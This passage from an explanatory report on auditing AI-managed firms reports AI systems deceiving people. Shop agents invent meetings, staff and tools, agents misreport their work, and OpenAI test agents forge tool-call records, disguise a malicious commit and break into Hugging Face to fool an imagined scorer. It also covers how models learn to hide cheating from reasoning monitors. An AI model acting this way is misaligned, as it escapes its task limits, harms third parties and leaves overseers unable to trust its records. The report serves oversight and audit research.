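Training might also make traces more informative. Anwar and colleagues start from conditional mutual information, written I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already knows the prompt. The value is zero if the model writes the same trace whatever it goes on to do.

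They prove that a trace can help a monitor only if this value is above zero, but that a positive value is not enough. Let Y be the property that the monitor is looking for. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is what the trace reveals about Y, and the second is everything else it reveals about the output. Suppose Y is whether an order exceeds the firm's $50,000 approval limit. A trace that explains the choice of supplier in detail but doesn't mention quantity or price reveals a lot about the order but may reveal nothing about Y. Anwar and colleagues also show that reading the trace can raise the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), so a better monitor can't make up for a trace that leaves Y out.

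This qualifies the argument by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to hide misconduct when the task requires written reasoning. If a task requires a trace, the trace must contain information about the output, but that information may not concern the misconduct.

The remedy is to give the model extra reward when the trace it wrote for an attempt predicts the output better than the average trace does. For each attempt, the software compares the probability of the output given that attempt's trace with its average probability given each of the 16 traces the model wrote for the same prompt. This method doesn't require anyone to define cheating. Added to the runs with a monitor, it cut cheating to 12% on Python, 1% on maths and 26% on Lean, and the monitor's verdicts were right 89%, 94% and 51% of the time, respectively. The maths model lost some accuracy, giving 19% correct answers, compared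 with 24% for a model trained on a reward without the flaw.

In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to repair models whose traces had already become harder to monitor. One model had learned to write shorter traces, which a firm paying per token might want. Its monitorability score on a set of science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, and the repair recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Another model had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor, which caught 1.4% of the cases. After the repair, the monitor caught 37%, and the share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 86% to 27%.

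The closest of their cases to a business is a customer-support agent that Haskins and colleagues had trained on invented documents. Some of the documents taught it to conceal product defects. Others said that a monitor read its reasoning and that it would be shut down if the monitor caught it. The agent learned to make its concealment harder to see, although the documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning and no one graded the traces. In Anwar and colleagues' reproduction, the agent denied a real defect in 56% of conversations, and a monitor reading the traces caught 40% of those denials. After the repair, it denied defects in 25% of conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

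Anwar and colleagues separate two ways in which such training can work. It can make the trace show what the model is doing while the model behaves as before, which they call revelation, or it can change the model's behaviour, which they call replacement. Their results include both. An auditor can use revelation to learn about a manager's habits. Replacement produces a different manager, and its candid traces are little help in explaining why the earlier one dropped supplier A in March.

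Yan and Hewitt's remedy works almost entirely by making cheating visible in the reasoning traces. They showed a language model examples of high-scoring and low-scoring attempts and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again with that description in half of its prompts, but removed it when they updated the model, so that the model learned to write about the reward without being told of it. The monitor caught 85% of cheating attempts, up from 18%, although the average cheating rate fell only from 87% to 79%. In some traces, the model openly stated that it preferred whichever response carried Gemini's label. On the preference task, however, the monitor also began to falsely flag models that had learned the even split correctly.

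Most tests of these remedies used models that researchers had deliberately spoiled or trained on faulty rewards. Anwar and colleagues also tested theirs on ordinary models, and on three sets of safety tests monitors became better at predicting from the traces whether an answer would be unsafe. They have yet to establish whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in more capable agents. The remedies also differ slightly from what an auditor needs, because the theory behind them concerns properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats or an order exceeds a limit. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory applies to properties of the process that produced the output, which is what the auditor needs to know about in the supplier case.

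### How far models can steer their own reasoning

Training can reshape a model's reasoning trace even if the model could not do so when asked, so none of the training results requires a model to hide anything on purpose. A model that could reword its reasoning on request would pose an additional problem, but the evidence on this in March 2026 was encouraging. OpenAI published a study that month of how well models can control their own traces, and described the models' limitations as reassuring for safety. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the study gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lower-case letters, and that the models mostly failed to comply.

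Six months later, the results were different. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% for control over its trace, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 60.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, calls such control undesirable because it makes the trace less trustworthy as evidence. In one of the card's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present was enough for it to occasionally evade a monitor of its traces.

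The card also reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in OpenAI's standard tests, which compare monitors given only the trace, only the actions, or both. A monitor given both is much like an auditor with the trace and the action log. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that results for this kind of monitor were also "significantly lower" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, so adding the actions did not make up for what the trace had lost.

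OpenAI argues that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI assigned these flags by reading the models' traces, and it says Astra's traces contain less incriminating material. Part of the drop could therefore reflect less evidence in the traces rather than less misconduct. Tests based on the models' actions support the claim better. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refused command in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

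### What developers say about grading

OpenAI does not know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. According to the system card, this control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure from grading the trace. That does not rule out the indirect pressure that Drori and Hadida study, which reaches the trace through the grading of outputs.

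Developers have also graded traces by accident, which can happen if the software that scores an answer receives the whole response, including the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting this happen more than once, but notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable traces in its case for safety. The post also praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, but OpenAI has disclosed the same kind of accident, in a post that outside researchers saw in draft. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI revised that post to address the researchers' most important criticisms.

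A firm that buys a model can't check whether the developer graded the model's reasoning traces during training. If two leading developers graded traces by accident, at least one of them while trying hard not to, then a developer's statement that it never grades traces is evidence of its policy more than of how the model was actually trained.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model can also leave less evidence by doing more of its reasoning without writing it down. The system card reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models when it must answer immediately, without a trace. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found that this ability grows along with control over the trace, and it has no plans to sell a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. Even with reasoning switched on, a model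 could still write a short trace for a decision it could have made without one.

Astra's design may also make its reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers. An ordinary Transformer, the design behind most language models, sends each token through a stack of layers once. A looped one can send it through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes the next word. Forkast says the design makes Astra's traces much less legible. The experts whom Fortune interviewed were less sure, and worried mainly that other companies might follow OpenAI and extend the technique until no readable steps remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the new architecture does not explain the change in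 Astra's control over its trace.

### A firm that rewards clean records

An AI-run firm has reasons to prefer records that look good to an auditor, and it can act on those reasons without intending to deceive. It might retrain its AI managers on past audit findings, rewrite their instructions after a critical report, or replace the managers whose records lead to problems in audits. The experiments cover some of these practices.

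| What the firm does | Closest experiment | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains managers on auditors' verdicts about their traces | Baker and colleagues; Anwar and colleagues | Business decisions, and verdicts that arrive a few times a year |
| Grades only the decision log or the owner's report | Drori and colleagues; Hadida and colleagues | Whether this changes the traces behind purchasing or hiring |
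| Rewards results that its own rules forbid | Yan and Hewitt | Rewards that depend on months of decisions |
| Trains managers on its audit manual | Haskins and colleagues | An ordinary manual, with no lessons in concealment or threat of shutdown |
| Tells managers how their records should read | OpenAI's tests of control over the trace | Whether managers then conceal real business motives |
| Keeps the managers with the cleanest files | None of these | The whole arrangement |

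Retraining is the best-tested case, but in the experiments the model received feedback on every attempt for 1,000 steps or more. An auditor who reads a sample of traces each quarter applies far less pressure, so the effect might be weaker, or it might only take longer to appear.

Instructions would affect the decision log and the owner's report more easily than the reasoning trace. The log and the report are ordinary output, which a model writes as instructed. If a firm tells its AI manager to keep anything that could look like retaliation out of the log, the manager will probably do so, whatever the reason for the order. The trace has been harder to influence. In the study by Gema and colleagues, a warning about monitoring made little difference to what models disclosed in it. But that study used open-weight models, and Astra's scores suggest that this difference between the trace and the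 log is shrinking.

Selecting models by their traces could have a similar effect, even though it doesn't change any model. Suppose a firm tries 20 versions of its AI manager, and ten of them punish suppliers that complain to regulators. Five of those ten write about it in their traces. The firm discards these five and keeps the other 15 versions, of which five still punish suppliers. The share of offenders has fallen from a half to a third, but reading the traces, which caught half of the original offenders, will catch none of those that remain.

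Commercial models differ enough for this to matter. If a firm chose GPT-4.1 over the wordier Grok 4.1 Fast because GPT-4.1's hiring files raised fewer questions about race, it would also be choosing the model with less trace text for an auditor to search.

A firm can't tell from clean reasoning traces alone whether it has kept a manager that rarely cheats or one whose cheating doesn't show in its traces. Zhou and Tao found near-zero monitor readings both in training runs where the model rarely cheated and in runs where it cheated almost all the time, and concluded that developers need a separate check on what the model does. An AI-run firm could correct its managers using delivery records, payments and supplier complaints, and read their traces only as a test whose results are never used in training or selection.

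The firm should also be able to tell the auditor which versions of the manager it discarded and why, what it told the current version about keeping records, and whether it used earlier audit findings in training. If mentions of complaints disappeared from the traces in the month after a critical audit, the auditor should compare the orders from before and after to see whether the manager stopped dropping suppliers that complained or only stopped writing about it.

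## Observations of businesses run by AI agents

AI agents have also run small businesses with real money and customers, and in 2026 one of them dismissed a human employee. These businesses leave records that a simulation lacks, such as bank entries, customers' messages and staff recollections. But nobody planted a cause for the agents' decisions, as researchers did in the hiring experiments, so an auditor can usually check a stated reason only against the other records.

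### An office shop and an imaginary meeting

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with real customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler without making this apparent to Claudius, so the wholesaler's messages were not an independent record. Anthropic gave Claudius a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context.

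Records like these can explain some bad decisions. Claudius priced metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without doing any research, and an action log would show a quote with no search before it. Its discounts are harder to explain. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. An auditor could date the plan and the next discount, but couldn't tell from either one why Claudius resumed the discounts. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests, a cause that would not appear in the shop's records.

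On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, at which security told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was a person. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to work.

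An auditor who had only the notes would find an incident record that appeared complete, with a fault, a meeting with the right department and a cause. Anthropic knew that the explanation was false. But although it had built the model and could read the messages and notes, it says it does not understand exactly what triggered the episode.

### Approvals and an invented pricing team

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop got newer Claude models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but granted about eight for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An auditor who checked only that each concession had been approved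 would have passed this control, but comparing the number of approvals with the number of refusals shows how weak it was. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

Some decisions remained unexplained. The shop sold hats with its own brand name very cheaply, and Anthropic is "not entirely sure why".

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of just over $14,000. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), staff could check almost every customer conversation but not all of the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, so other language models read those. Some models scanned short stretches in real time. They could detect obvious misconduct but often lacked the context to tell whether a statement was true. A reasoning model occasionally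 searched longer stretches of the history.

Andon Labs also let the agents write private notes, which it read despite telling them that nobody else could. It instructed agents running on reasoning models to summarise their reasoning, because some would otherwise produce only tool calls. It concedes that a more capable model could detect that its output was monitored and keep its real motives out of the summary.

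The most instructive case for an auditor involves an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small downloadable model from OpenAI. When someone from Andon Labs asked who made sure that prices were fair, the agent described a nonexistent pricing team with four roles. It wrote that at least two of the four reviewed every price change and that the process was "documented and audited regularly". When asked for names, the model noted in its reasoning that it had none, considered placeholders and picked four names, including Maria Chen as compliance officer. The trace proves that the model made up the names, but not whether it believed the team existed.

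Another agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to use a script that filled Amazon shopping carts for a person to approve. When accused of lying, it replied that the script ran on a server where staff would not see it in the list of tools. Asked for details, it supplied a name, five inputs and a list of outputs. It never admitted that the script did not exist, even when threatened with shutdown. Questioning the agent produced a more detailed fiction, whereas questioning a human manager about a control can expose inconsistencies. A list of the tools the software gave the agent would have shown whether its claim was true.

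Reports to the owner could be wrong too. During a promotion, one agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. In a message asking Andon Labs for guidance, the agent listed the sale as a "major cash injection", a claim that could be checked only against a record of payments received.

Andon Labs warns that deception is hard to tell apart from hallucination and forgetfulness. An agent may misstate the status of an order because the correct information no longer fits in its context, or because it did not use a tool to check. To determine which of these happened, an auditor would need the context the agent had when it wrote the message.

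### The dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in spring 2026 under an AI manager called Luna. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a corporate card, a phone, email and access to the security cameras. It hired the staff, although Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Luna decides. According to NBC News, the founders gave Luna its initial priorities and still approve significant purchases. About two weeks after the opening, someone in an online discussion asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business* with a description of its week, listing decisions that it said no human had approved first, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. This may be true, but it is Luna's own account, and Luna attached no log.

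The public can see more of the records behind the dismissal. Under the staff handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or termination. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes Luna answering one message about a late arrival by saying that the store would simply open when the employee got there. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. If so, an auditor relying on Luna's entries would have seen only about a third of the late arrivals.

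The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributed the delay to the handbook having "disappeared" from Luna's memory. But Luna found it when staff asked for "a deep memory search", so the text must still have been in storage. An auditor who inspected the stored files could wrongly conclude that Luna knew the rule and ignored it. The context saved for each decision would show whether the model had been given the rule.

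Forgetting may not fully explain the leniency either. With the handbook in front of it, Luna still recommended only a documented verbal warning, milder than the written warning in its policy. Its stated reason was "no prior formal step on file". The policy may not have strictly applied, because it covered unexcused lateness and Luna had kept excusing the employee.

An Andon Labs staff member then told Luna that there had already been several offline conversations about the lateness, and asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna now concluded that the warnings had not worked and recommended dismissal. The Indian Express's *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) relays these details from TIME magazine, which had seen the store's management logs. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, acknowledged to TIME that the staff member had asked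 "a leading question".

The lateness, the earlier conversations and the staff member's hint could each have been the deciding factor. The hint resembles the professor's opinion in Young's experiments, which models often followed without giving it as a reason. The log does not show which of the three was decisive, but it does contain the hint. If Andon Labs had kept only Luna's final recommendation, the dismissal would have looked like an ordinary application of the attendance policy. The evidence for the earlier conversations is weaker, because Luna had no record of them and took the staff member's word.

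The Star also reports that Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones made the same decision, and weaker ones hesitated more. This suggests that the decision was not specific to Claude Opus 4.8, the model Luna was using. To find out whether the leading question mattered, Andon Labs would have to replay the scenario without it.

In a later entry, Luna recorded that the employee had left the shop unattended and added that the incident "reinforces the separation already greenlit". The entry shows that the dismissal was approved before the incident, so the incident cannot have caused that decision. If a summary of the employee's file listed incidents without dates, an auditor could easily mistake this one for one of the grounds for dismissal.

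The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that saying so in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants". A reason that makes the manager look bad is somewhat more believable than an excuse, but it is still only a stated reason. Luna also picked a painter based in Afghanistan. The likely cause, according to The Next Web, was a location menu on the review site Yelp, where Afghanistan comes near the top of the alphabet. An auditor would need a record of the web page to confirm this, because Luna's reasons for wanting a painter would not explain why it chose one in Afghanistan.

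### Who chooses what outsiders see

Published accounts of the dismissal disagree about what preceded it, which would matter in a dispute. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, but Luna's message, quoted by Mint, refers to no earlier formal step. Both could be right if the warnings were informal, but a reader would need the full log to find out.

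A reporter from Pirate Wires (2026) visited the shop, where a co-worker confirmed the dismissal, called the employee unreliable and described the AI manager as "a damn near non-entity". This independent account helps establish what happened, but the co-worker was in no better position than anyone else to know why Luna changed its recommendation.

Most of the evidence comes from businesses that Andon Labs built, and Andon Labs and Anthropic chose most of the excerpts. Andon Labs looks for misbehaviour, so its reports contain a lot of it. Customers at the office shops also tried to trick the agents, often several times a day. Andon Labs accepts that this makes the test less realistic.

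Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf to show customers its strangest purchases. The shelf is good evidence that Mona bought these things, and it was compiled by the baristas rather than the agent. But because it holds only the strangest purchases, it can't be used to estimate what share of Mona's orders were sensible.

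### How a false entry spreads

The journalist Evan Ratliff ran a similar experiment outside Andon Labs. In 2025 he started HurumoAI, a small company staffed by AI agents, and described it in *Wired* and on his podcast *Shell Game*. The agents gave him progress reports on work that had never happened, including user testing of the company's product. The reports went into the agents' memory, and the agents then treated the work as done.

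This can happen because a model retains nothing from one session to the next unless software saves it and puts it back into the context. A saved note that user testing finished on Friday may look the same whether it came from a test report, came from a person or was made up by the model. In the next session, the model reads the note, plans a launch based on it and saves the plan. In the session after that, it finds two entries that agree, although the second was based on the first.

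In the supplier case, suppose the AI manager notes in February that supplier B has promised spare capacity, although it never contacted B. In March it moves the order to B and gives the capacity as its reason. The monthly report to the owner repeats the reason, and a later supplier review cites the report. An auditor would find four consistent records, but the last three all depend on the false February note, so more entries like them would not support the claim. The auditor would have to trace the claim back to February and look for an independent record of a matching call or email.

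The March trace could still be faithful, because the false note may have caused the order to move, much as the pricing agents' notes affected their prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. An auditor who believed the note could be right about why the firm acted but wrong about the facts, while one who noticed the error could wrongly conclude that the note was written to hide the real reason.

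People can also plant false entries. During a vote on a name for Project Vend's chief executive, an employee told Claudius that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It eventually announced that Mihir, the employee who had suggested the name, was the actual chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to intervene and give the post to Seymour.

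An agent's style can also intensify over time. Andon Labs describes a chief executive agent that was waiting for staff to handle customers' refunds. It began reasoning in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same language. The trace was long and the agent hid nothing, but an auditor would learn little from it except that the refunds were stuck.

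Anthropic had more success when it made Claudius follow procedures. Claudius's quotes became more realistic after it had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. Checks like these also help an auditor, because the action log then records a search before each quote.

If the firm deletes the false note about B's capacity, the AI manager will stop relying on it, but the auditor will no longer be able to see what the manager relied on in March. Bookkeepers correct a wrong entry by leaving it in place and adding a second one that reverses it. A firm could similarly keep the old note in a dated archive and give its AI manager only the corrected version.

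## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers tried to establish why a group of AI agents had attacked a company. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some of its usual safeguards switched off, rather than using them to run a firm. The researchers had a much fuller record than the published excerpts from the AI-run shops, including the agents' raw reasoning traces. Why an agent acted is also the hardest question for a firm's auditor, who is likely to have far less evidence.

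In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart, but on July 8 some of them found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 10 and July 13, they used login credentials they had found exposed online, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private data and code. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents might be responsible.

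### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

The investigators relied on two main records. One was a copy of the message board. It had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens.

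The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To compare what different agents were doing, the investigators found moments when an agent had seen the time, such as by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Such an error could affect a finding about motive, because a message can't have influenced an action taken before it was posted.

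The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could read the agents' reasons, but they couldn't test a suspected reason by removing it and checking whether the agents still attacked.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to examine. The scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published report, which is why many published passages are paraphrases.

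### Tracing a message to a motive

Individual messages on the board were hard to interpret. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on the third visit, when they had more transcripts.

They therefore traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and read the reasoning around the point of writing. They also looked for agents that had read a message and checked what those agents did next. This showed how the attack began. The agent that started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar test. It reasoned that the dataset might be useful and that another agent might have credentials, and raised this on the board. A day later, a different agent found working credentials and posted them.

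Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and one of them had checked the method against a real flag, so they didn't need to steal the answers. Their reasoning and messages show that they were worried about being disqualified if they simply submitted a calculated flag. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. They hoped that Hugging Face held clues to how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

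The agents were apparently mistaken. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the calculated flag would have earned full marks. An auditor who knew how the test was scored but had only the action log would have struggled to explain why agents that already had the answer went to so much trouble.

To see how common this motive was, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model could tag an agent with more than one motive.

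| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. These motives overlap, since an agent might have wanted records of other attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail. The transcripts are good evidence that both motives were widespread, but the ranking is less certain because it depends on a model's judgment of which mattered more. An auditor would face the same difficulty if both the late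 deliveries and the complaint appeared in the purchasing manager's trace.

### Conclusions from conduct and from reasoning

Much of the account does not depend on the agents' reasoning being true, because the board shows what they shared and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

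The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task comes mainly from their reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). An action log could show that the instructions prohibited other approaches, but not that the agent had considered this before going ahead.

The agents' apparent generosity is easier to judge from their conduct and reasoning together. Many wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and some ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others information. Taking that risk makes their stated reason more credible, but their reasoning suggests that they sometimes had little to lose. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one of them concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

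The investigators' searches found very little reasoning about hiding from people. Yet one agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository with the label "isolated diagnostics", apparently to make it look harmless to whoever reviewed it. An auditor who looked for concealment only in the reasoning traces would probably have underestimated how much there was.

The agents also developed their own ways of approving actions. One posted a risky proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. In a firm's decision log, this could appear as a consultation that raised no objections. Another agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked system, and dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it. That control worked, but the agent that vetoed the email was the one that had found the stolen credentials.

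Approvals were hard to attribute because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Missing activity and false entries

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack. After they reported this gap, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, compiled with a simple search for the board's location.

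The investigators then repeated the test with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and believed they had found the agent behind another six. An auditor could test an AI manager's log the same way, using a sample of messages from the mail gateway.

Most transcripts still lacked a little activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts stopped early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's container, its isolated computing environment, reset to an earlier state. A reset also erased the agent's memory of the lost period. One agent later found messages it did not remember sending, so questioning it about them would have been useless.

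More seriously, agents had falsified the record of one or more tool calls in at least 96 transcripts in the larger set, about 7% of the total. An earlier search for deception had missed all of these. The investigators found that the false entries were small, obvious tests, and they found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the later search also missed some falsification that the investigators knew about from other evidence, and a careful forgery would be harder to find than a test.

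These entries only slightly weaken the findings on motive, which draw on the reasoning and messages of hundreds of agents. They would matter more in a case that depended on one tool call, such as a dispute over whether a purchasing manager actually looked up supplier A's deliveries.

### A suspect model as analyst

Three people could not read all of this in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

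It made some ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it summarised the malicious change labelled "isolated diagnostics", it did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators asked for a second review, and the analyst that did it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

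They noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but doubt they would have caught any. A second review by the same model offers little protection against a shared fault. Anthropic found that its shopkeeping agent and the AI acting as that agent's chief executive had many of the same blind spots.

The risk is lower when the model finds a passage in which an agent admits it is out of bounds, because a person can read the passage. Someone would have to search the transcripts again to check a finding of almost no attempts to deceive people. A firm's auditor could have a model from a different developer repeat such searches, and could plant known examples of misconduct to see how many it misses.

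### Why the agents left their reasoning alone

The agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning. At least a fifth of them clearly considered tampering with their transcripts, or about half by a looser count. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none. Many agents openly described their planned forgeries in the same transcripts they wanted the scorer to misread.

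Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid grading reasoning in training, which may have taught the agents that scorers don't look at it. The agents may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all.

This makes the traces more credible as evidence of what the agents planned, because an agent that expects nobody to read its reasoning has little reason to fake it. But an AI manager could easily learn from the firm's instructions or its own training that auditors read its traces, which might then no longer be candid. The finding also covers only deliberate alteration, not influences that a model leaves out unintentionally, as the hiring models may have done with race.

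The evidence that the agents did not shape their reasoning is also somewhat circular, because it comes mostly from that reasoning. The message board offers a partial check. The agents used it to organise their work on false tool records, so a joint effort to stage their reasoning would probably have left messages there as well, though an agent acting alone might have left none.

### OpenAI's explanation

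OpenAI also had access to the training records, but its explanation differs from the investigators'. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and that they attacked Hugging Face to find or steal answers. The tags partly support this, since 89 of the 100 agents were interested in solutions or other attempts. But OpenAI's explanation leaves out the imagined scorer, which explains why agents that could already calculate their flags kept going. The difference matters because hiding the answers more securely would not have stopped an agent that was looking for the scorer.

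The two reports also seem to conflict over falsified records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and guess that a model scoring the test would have read the same transcripts. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but its report does not explain the discrepancy. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

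The investigators' report and OpenAI's both say the Hugging Face credentials were discovered at about 9:40 UTC on July 10, but the investigators mention two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14.

OpenAI's best evidence on causes comes from comparing tasks and test conditions, not from what any agent wrote about its motives. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Together, these patterns suggest that agents turned to the board when they were stuck and had time to keep trying. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary tests, giving agents the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. It changed both together,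 so the tests don't show which one made the difference.

The report also covers decisions by OpenAI staff, which the agents' traces could not explain. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert connected the suspicious activity to the board and advised that there was no need to stop the test. An auditor asking why an AI-run firm did something might likewise have to ask why a person saw a warning and let the agents continue.

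### The terms of access

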